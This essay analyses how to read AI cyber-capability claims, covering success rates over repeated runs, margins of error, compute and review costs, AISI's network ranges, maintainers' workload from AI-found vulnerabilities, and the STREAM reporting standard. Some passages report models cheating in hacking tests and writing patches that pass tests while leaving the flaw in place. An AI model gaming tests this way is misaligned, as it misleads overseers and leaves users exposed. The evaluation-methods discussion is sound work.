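A more serious objection is that Fort showed the models the right function and sometimes gave them hints, such as to consider what happens when a number wraps around. That removes most of the search. Half of the programs in CyberGym-E2E have more than 600,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 82% of the flaws when Shi and colleagues gave it an input that caused the crash, but it succeeded in only 19% of tasks when it had to find the flaw itself. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what the models would do in a full search.

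He replies that a well-designed system would pick out suspicious functions and hand them to the model one at a time. A company could even have a cheap model read every function. But small models wrongly flagged the patched code two thirds of the time, and at that rate a program with 10,000 sound functions would produce more than 6,000 false alarms. Ordinary code is probably easier to judge, so the real number should be lower, but someone would have to measure it. Fort's tests therefore show that small models can recognize some of the flaws that made Mythos famous, but not that small models could have found them.

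Negative controls have their own limits. Yang and colleagues also gave their models repaired versions of all 265 code changes, and the judge, another AI model, never ruled that a report had correctly identified the removed flaw as still present. The researchers warn that this result does not measure false alarms. The judge could reject a report because the flaw was gone, even if the tested model had claimed it was still there. Repaired code may also contain other flaws, so a report about something else is not necessarily wrong.

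### Which software the tests cover

A recall figure applies only to software like that in the test. CyberGym-E2E covers memory errors in open-source programs written in C and C++. Yang and colleagues used nine well-known projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Pellew and Raza used 26 small Python applications whose developers had made them vulnerable on purpose, for teaching and contests.

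DARPA ran its contest with a health research agency, ARPA-H, and the organizers chose some health-care software. But Zhang and colleagues list no planted flaws in the three health-care projects, so the 86% doesn't measure recall on them. The organizers also left five projects out of the scoring because the projects lacked the small test programs that feed inputs to the code. One was the core of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices.

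Schneier and Lie argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They expect Mythos to do worst on industrial control systems, the software inside medical devices, and the systems of regional banks. They add that an attacker who knows one of these fields well could make up for much of the model's weakness.

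A commenter on Schneier's blog asked whether anyone would need a model as good as Mythos for such systems, since their software is typically insecure. Both points could be true. A model might find a smaller share of the flaws in a hospital's infusion pump than in Firefox, but still find more flaws in the pump because fewer people have looked for them there. That would be enough for an attacker, but the pump's manufacturer would need to know what share the model finds, which it could measure by planting flaws in a copy of its own software.

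## Attempts, success rates and compute cost

The manufacturer would also have to decide how many times to run the model on that copy. A model may find a planted flaw on its first run or only on its fiftieth, and it would be true in both cases that the model "found the flaw".

The calculation behind the rule of three also gives the chance of at least one success. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at some task, then in *k* independent runs that chance is

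1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that succeeds in only 5% of its runs has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 runs.

| Success rate per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

A developer who announces one success without the number of runs could have a model from any row of this table.

Counts of tasks that a model solved "at least once" raise the same problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges (91%) at least once. On a separate set of tests, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91% and the 59% are not comparable, because a model can solve a challenge at least once and still fail most of its tries. If the model had ten tries at each short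 challenge, a 21% success rate per try would be enough to solve about 20 of them.

When a report omits the success rate per trial, readers can sometimes work out its limits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. Mythos Preview had six trials at each flaw, or 246 in all, and gained full control of the engine at least once on 21 of the 41. Its success rate per trial was therefore between 8.5%, if it succeeded once on each of the 21, and 51%, if it succeeded in all six trials on each.

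The count also depends on what testers accept as a success. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, a model has to retrieve a secret that only a working exploit can reach. Mythos Preview retrieved it 226 times within a two-hour limit, but used the intended flaw in only 157 of those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved it 36 times, 15 of them through the intended flaw. Mythos was therefore about six times as successful as the older model counting all retrievals, and about ten times as successful counting only those that used the intended flaw. Both counts are valid, since an attacker could use any flaw that works, but a developer could report whichever ratio sounded better. Some recorded successes are not real because the model cheated, and AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking tests.

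### When the simple formula fails

The formula applies to repeated runs at one task. It can be badly wrong if *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model can exploit one of 20 flaws every time but can never exploit the other 19. Its average success rate is 5%, and the formula with that rate gives a 92% chance of success within 50 runs. But 50 runs at each flaw will produce an exploit for only one of the 20. Whenever some tasks are easier than others, using the average rate in the formula overstates how many tasks the model will solve over repeated runs. A developer can prevent this mistake by publishing the number of successes for each task.

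The reported rate will also be too high if testers stop as soon as the model succeeds. Suppose a model's true success rate is 5%, and testers run it until its first success and report one success in that number of runs. The rates they report will average about 16%, because some testers will see a success on the first or second run and report 100% or 50%. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by stopping for a reason other than success. AISI has published a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

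### The Firefox test

The 181 working Firefox exploits that Carlini and colleagues reported came from 250 attempts by Mythos, a success rate of 72.4%. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs in web pages. Mythos also gained partial control in another 29 attempts, while Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits.

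Anthropic's description of the test gives the same totals, but it counts 50 categories of crash where Help Net Security counts 50 flaws. Different crashes can have the same underlying cause, so there may have been fewer than 50 separate flaws. Anthropic also ran the test without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage when someone takes over the code behind a web page, so the 72.4% is not the chance that Mythos could break into a Firefox user's computer. Every attempt started from a crash that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the test measured how well Mythos builds exploits, not how well it finds flaws.

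Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos wrote one browser exploit that combined four flaws to get past a sandbox. This is good evidence that Mythos can sometimes do so, but they give no success rate.

The 72.4% also needs a margin of error. If all 250 attempts were independent, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.724 × 0.276 / 250),

or about 5.5 percentage points. But five attempts at the same flaw are unlikely to be independent, because an easy flaw will probably yield to most of them and a hard one to none. If the five always agreed, the test would contain only 50 separate pieces of information. Replacing 250 with 50 in the formula gives a margin of about 12 points.

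The truth is probably somewhere between these two. Statisticians describe how closely results in a group agree with a number *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* attempts per flaw, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.5, the margin for the Firefox test is about 9.6 points. AISI has published a statistical method, HiBayES, for grouped results like these. If Anthropic listed how many of the five attempts succeeded on each flaw, readers could do the calculation themselves.

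Even without that list, the total shows that Mythos exploited at least 37 of the 50 flaws, because it could produce no more than five of the 181 exploits from any one flaw. If every flaw had been equally easy, it would almost certainly have exploited all 50, according to the repeated-attempts formula. If it exploited only 37, there were about 13 that it could hardly ever exploit.

The groups may also be larger than five. Anthropic scored the test a second time with the top two bugs removed, presumably because attempts that began from different crashes had ended up exploiting the same bugs. If so, attempts from different crashes also tended to have similar results, and the margin could be wider than 12 points.

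The conclusion that Mythos is far better at this task than Opus 4.6 still holds. Even with a 20-point margin of error, its success rate would be above 50%, against less than 1% for Opus 4.6. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Help Net Security calls it a roughly 90-fold jump, but Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in 250 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.9%. At 2.9% the jump would be 25-fold, and at 0.1% it would be more than 700-fold.

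### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

Carlini and colleagues also ran a much broader test on roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
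|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Level 3 | 1 | A handful at levels 3 and 4 |
| Level 4 | 0 | (included above) |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

The ten complete takeovers were of separate programs with all available fixes installed. They amount to 0.14% of runs, compared with Mythos's 72% success rate in the Firefox test. The rates differ because every Firefox attempt began with a known crash, while most of the 7,000 entry points probably led to no flaw that anyone could use. A press release could accurately report either figure as Mythos's success rate.

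This test compares models well because each had the same number of runs at the same targets and the researchers reported the total. But one run per entry point doesn't show whether the ten takeovers were easy or lucky. If Mythos can take over those ten programs every time and the others never, 50 runs at each entry point would still produce takeovers at only ten. If every entry point had the same 0.14% chance per run, 50 runs at each would produce takeovers at about 480. The researchers could narrow this range with little compute by repeating the test on the ten programs and on a few hundred random entry points. If the model succeeded again on nearly all of the ten, luck would have played little part.

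### The lucky run and the whole search

The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, while the whole search of about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000.

Carlini and colleagues give both the $50 and the $20,000 figures, and warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. At an average of at most $20 a run, somebody with $50 could expect to pay for two or three runs and would almost certainly have missed the flaw. The $50 figure is useful for estimating the cost of repeating the find if one already knew which file to examine. Most readers want to know what an attacker or a defender would have to spend, and the $20,000 figure is a better estimate of that.

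But the search also turned up several dozen other findings, so it would be unfair to charge the full $20,000 to a single flaw. A better measure is the compute cost per confirmed finding:

total compute cost of the search / number of confirmed findings.

The total cost has to include the runs that found nothing, and the cost per finding depends on what counts as a finding. If reviewers had confirmed 40 of the OpenBSD findings, the cost would be at most $500 each. If only flaws as serious as the published one counted, and that was the only one, the cost per finding would be up to $20,000. Similarly, if the November scan that found 41 real bugs in curl, including five vulnerabilities, had cost $1,000 (an invented figure), the cost would have been about $24 per bug or $200 per vulnerability.

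The same post reports that several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. It doesn't give an exact count of confirmed findings, so readers cannot tell whether finding a vulnerability cost less in FFmpeg than in OpenBSD.

The reported cost of an exploit may also exclude the cost of finding the flaw. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000 in computing. It puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that the vulnerability will be serious. An attacker who didn't already know of a flaw would have to pay for both steps, plus any failed attempts not included in the $2,000.

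Cost per success can also show a lack of progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was similar to or slightly higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol found several new flaws in widely used software, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them.

Developers should publish the number of tokens used as well as the cost in dollars, because prices per token change and a developer may pay less than its customers do. The compute cost also excludes the cost of having people check the findings.

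### The UK AI Security Institute's network tests

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its reports are useful to compare with company announcements because they usually give the number of attempts and the conditions, and often the budget.

The best recent example is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range so far. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find. The builders of Zero Energy planted none, so a model had to find weaknesses that they did not know about. Constantin gives these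 results:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI reported that the two Astra models succeeded in "every completed run". This wording leaves out incomplete runs, and a tester could raise a success rate by calling failures incomplete. Here the exclusion seems fair. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if that run counts as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12. If the model had instead crashed the network or run out of money, the run should count as a failure.

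The median is also the right figure to publish for cost and time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and Constantin's headline gives the five-hour figure. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Quoting the quickest run is a milder form of the OpenBSD problem, because every run succeeded and an attacker would not have had to pay for failures. The median doesn't show how much the most expensive runs cost, so it would be useful to publish the range too.

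After 12 successes in 12 runs, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, the 95% upper confidence bound given by the exact version of the rule of three. A larger uncertainty is that all 12 runs were on the same network. They show how reliably the model can break into Zero Energy, but they provide only one data point for estimating how many real companies' networks it could break into.

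The test conditions limit the claim further. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the researchers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. Disabling the safeguards was sensible for measuring what a model can do, since a criminal might find a way around them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

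The lack of defenders matters because the model could take 15 hours and act conspicuously without being stopped. In July, AISI had listed active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts among the features its ranges still lacked. A model that succeeds in every run on an unmonitored network might succeed in few or none if defenders shut it out at the first alert.

More runs could not have corrected for the setup error, because repetition reduces only random error and this error was part of the network. To find out how much the head start mattered, testers would have to fix the error and run the model again, or check whether the successful runs depended on it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so if it had the same head start, the error alone did not make the network easy.

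Results from smaller tests need more caution. In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed an easier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* notes that an earlier version of Mythos had also managed three of ten. The difference between the two versions of Mythos could be due to chance. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six and three would happen about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts and 26% to 88% for six.

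AISI was more careful when it compared the same two companies' models on its hardest short challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a difference that AISI described as within the margin of error, according to Slashdot. Without that caveat, many readers would have concluded that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic.

### Whether the budget was large enough

A success rate also depends on how much computing the testers allow in each run. AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the token budget raised success on hacking tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. They concluded that tests need much larger budgets than testers commonly assume, but cautioned that larger samples could shift their success curves.

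Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the limit adds five percentage points. It would have succeeded in 25% of runs with half the limit, and it should succeed in 50% with 16 times the limit. In AISI's tests, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, so a run with the larger limit might cost about $160, which would deter few serious attackers. The success rate cannot rise past 100%, and on some tasks it may level off much earlier.

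The Zero Energy results show how much a limit could affect the success rate. No run in AISI's earlier tests with the 50-million-token limit cost more than $60. If the researchers had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra at $60 a run, the $50 run would still have succeeded, but at least half of the 12 runs would not have finished, and the model would have scored between one and six out of 12. A reader might have concluded that the model was unreliable, when the low score was due to the small budget.

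A developer has to give both the number of runs and the budget for each run, because the same total number of tokens can come from a thorough test or a useless one. In the example with a 30% success rate, two runs of 50 million tokens have a 51% chance of at least one success, while a single run of 100 million has only a 35% chance, so shorter runs are a better use of the same tokens. But no model had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hundred runs of 10 million, or one billion tokens in total, would have produced no successes.

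Testers sometimes have a good reason to set a low token limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. In February, the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, given a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks. The researchers said that without the limit, success rates would be too high for them to calculate a length.

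A fixed compute limit is useful for comparing models, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the most a model can do. It can also distort the comparison. AISI's later work found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

Models do not always use their full budget. In half of the ExploitBench trials, the software around the model encouraged it to continue if it stopped too early and warned it to finish when it was close to the limit of 300 turns. Cheng and colleagues report those conditions along with the results. If a developer says only that a model had 300 turns, readers cannot tell whether it gave up after 20, in which case its failure would be little evidence of what it could do with all 300.

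Testers can often tell from existing runs whether the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out. They can use the time at which each successful run succeeded to calculate what the rate would have been at half the budget. If nearly all the successes came in the first tenth of the budget, a larger one would probably add little. If several came just before the limit, the published rate is too low for an attacker with a larger budget. When a model never succeeds, testers can look instead at how many steps of the attack it completed and whether it was still making progress when they stopped it.

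## The human work of checking findings

A run in the OpenBSD search cost about $20 on average, which would pay for 12 minutes of review at $100 an hour. Most reports take much longer to check, so a developer that publishes only its computing costs may leave out most of the cost of its findings.

### From candidate to fix

Triage usually has six steps, though reviewers may change the order:

1. Reproduce the flaw. The reviewer runs the model's test input, or follows its instructions, on the right version of the software.
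2. Remove duplicates. One mistake can cause crashes in several places, so the reviewer traces each crash back to its cause.
3. Judge reach and severity. The reviewer works out whether an attacker's data can get to the faulty code, what access the attacker would need and how much harm would follow.
4. Look for an existing fix in newer versions of the software.
5. Write a report that the maintainer can act on, if possible with a suggested fix.
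6. Answer the maintainer's questions and objections.

The first step has become easier. Stenberg says AI-written reports now often include a good reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the problem. People used to find reproducers difficult to write, but now it takes "a prompt or two".

Removing duplicates is hard because there is no natural unit to count. On Anthropic's dashboard, a single security advisory for FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, covers three separate findings. One finding in FreeBSD has two CVE numbers. A developer's total could therefore depend on whether it counts findings, advisories or CVEs, even if everyone agreed about the flaws in the code.

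Reviewers who skip the fourth step waste the maintainer's time with reports that describe real flaws but come too late to be useful. By September, Garrity had found 18 cases in Anthropic's public ledger of findings where the maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. In another case, AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

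Reading the report can also create work. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long. He would like a person to write a short first paragraph. A commenter on his blog who had worked on the Linux kernel's guidance for such reports added that the reports list so many alarming consequences that a maintainer finds it hard to put a report aside for later.

Maintainers then do much of the checking again. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on security reports. He verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, finds out when the mistake entered the code, writes a public advisory and discusses it all with the reporter and the rest of curl's security team.

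### The full cost of a confirmed finding

To include the reviewers, a developer can add their time to the computing cost:

full cost per confirmed finding = (computing cost + review hours × hourly cost) / number of confirmed findings.

Suppose a search costs $10,000 in computing and produces 100 reports. If reviewers spend four hours on each report and charge $100 an hour, reviewing costs $40,000.

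| | 90% precision | 20% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Reviewing | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Confirmed findings | 90 | 20 |
| Computing cost per finding | $111 | $500 |
| Full cost per finding | $556 | $2,500 |

In both cases the full cost is five times the computing cost. If computing cost half as much, the full cost at 90% precision would drop only from $556 to $500. If reviewers worked twice as fast, it would drop to $333.

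Automatic filters can help a great deal when precision is low. In the 20% case, suppose a filter with negligible running costs removes 40 of the 80 false reports before anyone reads them. Reviewers would then have 60 reports to check, and the full cost would fall to $1,700 per finding. If the filter also removed five of the 20 real flaws, the cost would be about $2,130, still lower than with no filter. A developer could report the saving without mentioning that the filter had lost a quarter of the real flaws, so cost per finding needs to come with an estimate of recall.

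The example assumes that a false report takes as long to check as a real one. Some false reports are quick to dismiss, while others take longer than real ones because the reviewer has to rule out every way the flaw might work. Developers should therefore publish the hours their reviewers spent, not an assumed average. The example also leaves out the maintainers' hours, which may be the larger share.

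### What happened to Anthropic's findings after review

Anthropic's figures show how many findings have reached maintainers and how many have led to a patch. The May figures come from Anthropic's first dashboard and from Garrity, and the November figures from the current dashboard.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Sent directly to maintainers | 1,129 | 3,225 |
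| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Nearly two thirds of the reports in November had gone directly to maintainers without the independent check that produced the 94.2% validity figure. These reports may contain false positives, and even maintainers who had asked for such reports had to do the checking that a security firm would otherwise have done.

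Outside firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings after outside review. Some of the others were presumably duplicates or flaws that someone else had already reported. Anthropic says many more are real bugs it has not yet reported because of limited capacity. Hiring more reviewers would therefore not be enough to clear the queue.

The queue is also growing. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its early pace of roughly 27 reports a day. Between May 22 and November 2, the total number of reports rose by only about 21 a day, while candidates rose by about 91 a day. At that reporting pace, Anthropic would need more than four years to report the candidates remaining in November, even if it stopped searching for new ones. This is a rough estimate because many candidates will never merit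 a report, and because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November total, which makes the pace look slower than it was.

### What a low patch count shows

About 12% of the reported findings had a known patch by November. Critics often quote a much lower count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) relays VulnCheck's finding that only 217 flaws had been fixed. That is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard gives 629.

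The two sources also differ on recent progress. VulnCheck counts 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over about the same period. Details of each finding appear in the ledger in stages, so it may lag behind. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully. Anthropic could settle the matter by explaining how the two counts relate.

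Even the higher count is weak evidence of how many reports were right. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May: many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason had become weaker by November, when all 1,596 reports from before May 22 were more than five months old. If all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch, though some later turned out to be duplicates.

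The third reason is more convincing, because organizations with paid staff have fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. If a low patch count meant the model was usually wrong, these companies should also have found little to fix.

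Anthropic also says that serious bugs found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average. It presumably calculated this from bugs that already had patches, which leaves out the slowest cases. A better figure would be the share of all bugs reported in a given month that were patched within 90 days. Readers could then compare months, because recent reports would have had as much time to be patched as older ones.

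A patch is good evidence that the code had a problem, but not that the problem was a vulnerability. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's 45 reports on curl, only five were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 when Stenberg wrote about them, so most of the fixes must have been for ordinary bugs.

An acknowledgment is even weaker evidence of validity than a patch. Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged when the maintainer has responded, even if the response was a rejection. At least 3,006 reports had a reply but no known patch in November. The dashboard does not show how many of these maintainers accepted and planned to fix, accepted but would not fix, or rejected. Readers could judge validity far better from that breakdown than from the patch count.

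### How maintainers describe the load

Curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received so many worthless AI-written reports that the payments seemed to be encouraging them. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He tried banning people, but they could open new accounts. Curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

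Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the bad reports had largely stopped by the spring. The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15% or 16%, roughly its 2024 level, and many more of the others described real bugs. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better AI tools probably mattered more. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

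Better reports did not reduce the work, because a maintainer can close a false report once someone has shown that it is false, but a real vulnerability needs a patch, an advisory and a new release. By May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. It once received 18 in 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, compares to two months of reports two years earlier. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year, well above his April forecast of about 50.

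Stenberg normally works 50 hours a week on curl, and more late at night. In May he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he worried about his colleagues. Curl's maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but thought it unlikely.

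The relief did not last, and since October 26 curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers may learn of some flaws slightly earlier. He accepts these drawbacks because all the key maintainers feel overloaded.

In May, Anthropic said that several other maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Under *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, its policy for these reports, Anthropic aims to send no more than maintainers can absorb. The average number of reports per project has nevertheless risen from 5.7 in May to 7.5 in November. A single project can receive far more than the average, as curl did when 45 reports arrived in one email, along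 with 23 ordinary bugs that the maintainers had not yet analyzed when Stenberg described the results.

### Whose effort counts

An attacker can skip most of triage, including removing duplicates, agreeing on a severity rating and writing a report. A flaw that someone else has already reported is still useful to an attacker until users install the fix. But an attacker has to build a working exploit, which a maintainer often doesn't need.

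Automatic checks such as crash detectors let attackers and defenders confirm that an error is real without reading the code. But only defenders have to fix the error without breaking anything else and then persuade people to update.

A claim about danger should therefore count only the work an attacker would do, and a claim about benefits to defenders should count everyone's work. A large amount of work for defenders should not reassure anyone worried about attacks, because it leaves flaws unpatched for longer. Stenberg warned in April that criminals could use the same tools to find flaws before projects had time to fix them.

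AI may eventually take over more of the fixing. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Newer models may do better, and most flaws are simpler than those six, but Stenberg had a similar experience in November. A few of Anthropic's suggested patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work out the fix.

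VulnCheck objects that OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 reports, shifts the work of validation to maintainers. That is true, but curl had asked for the reports, and Stenberg thinks other people would have found and reported the same problems anyway. The objection matters more for Anthropic's cost figures, which would not include the time maintainers spend on review. One commenter on Stenberg's blog estimated that reviewing an AI-written report takes 30 to 90 minutes. At that rate, curl's volunteers and staff would have spent 23 to 68 hours on the 45 reports, or roughly 5 to 14 hours for each of the five vulnerabilities, before fixing anything.

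### What developers could report about the checking

Four kinds of information would let readers judge the human work behind a claim. Anthropic already publishes some of it.

| Information | What Anthropic's dashboard shows |
|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | Nothing |
| Reviewer skill | Six outside security firms did the reviews |
| Agreement between reviewers | How often Claude and a firm chose the same severity |
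| Findings left unreviewed | 31,590 candidates without an outside review |

Hours spent checking should be the easiest figure to supply, at least for outside firms that bill for their time. Developers could give the total and the median per report, with separate figures for real and false reports. They could also ask a few maintainers to record their hours, since a developer has no other way to measure the work it passes on to them.

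A reviewer's skill affects how long it takes to check a finding and whether the finding is accepted. A specialist may check in 20 minutes a finding that would take a generalist a day, and someone who knows the project may reject a report that an outsider would accept. Developers need not name the reviewers, but could say how much experience the reviewers had and whether they had worked on that software before.

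Agreement between reviewers shows how far a verdict depends on who gave it. Anthropic reports that Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. They would have agreed on about 46% by chance, given how often each used each rating. A common correction for this, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which comes to 0.78 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is a good result overall, but the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings. The comparison is also between a model and its reviewers. It cannot show whether two firms would reach the same verdict on the same report.

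The number of unreviewed findings would be more useful if developers also reported how long those findings had been waiting. Garrity expects other researchers to find many of the same flaws while Anthropic works through its queue, and attackers may find some of them too.

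## What AI reporting standards and laws now require

Anthropic chose for itself which figures about its findings to publish. California requires large AI developers to publish the results of their tests for catastrophic risks, and New York will have similar rules from January 1, 2027, but neither state specifies which statistics developers must include. STREAM, a voluntary standard published in August 2025, is much more specific about what to report.

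### How STREAM works

Seven of STREAM's eight authors are from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the AI policy group GovAI or Stanford University, and the eighth is unaffiliated. McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist Righetti had written for judging reports on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The three lead authors each wrote an expanded version, then together merged their drafts and revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final draft to score two model reports, to check whether different readers would reach similar verdicts.

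The standard has 28 items in six groups. Its first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

| Group | Items | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attackers and capabilities the test concerns, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and an example question |
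| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
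| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did and in what conditions, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for judging the results, and any disagreements |

Some of the items are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people does not need the three items on automatic grading.

Several items make it harder for a developer to decide what a result means after seeing it. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they told a credible outsider this beforehand. In a hypothetical example, a developer tells the UK and US governments' AI institutes that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage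 points. Developers should also report how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release, because some teams have had only hours or days.

Scorers give each item one point, half a point or nothing. A report earns half a point for including an item's minimum and the full point if it also gives further details. For the item on uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and the full point also requires the number of runs. A report that gives only the number of runs gets nothing for that item.

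The minimum should have included the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect a model's average and best scores to be the most useful figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. In their example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs and reaches 68.8% in its best one. Its best score in 100 runs would probably be higher, so readers can't interpret a best score without knowing how many runs produced it.

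A report could also omit its computing limit (the maximum tokens or time) and still get full marks for elicitation. The limit is one of the extra details needed only for the full point, and scorers may award that point if a report has "all or most" of them. Yet the UK institute's network tests showed that the limit can determine the result.

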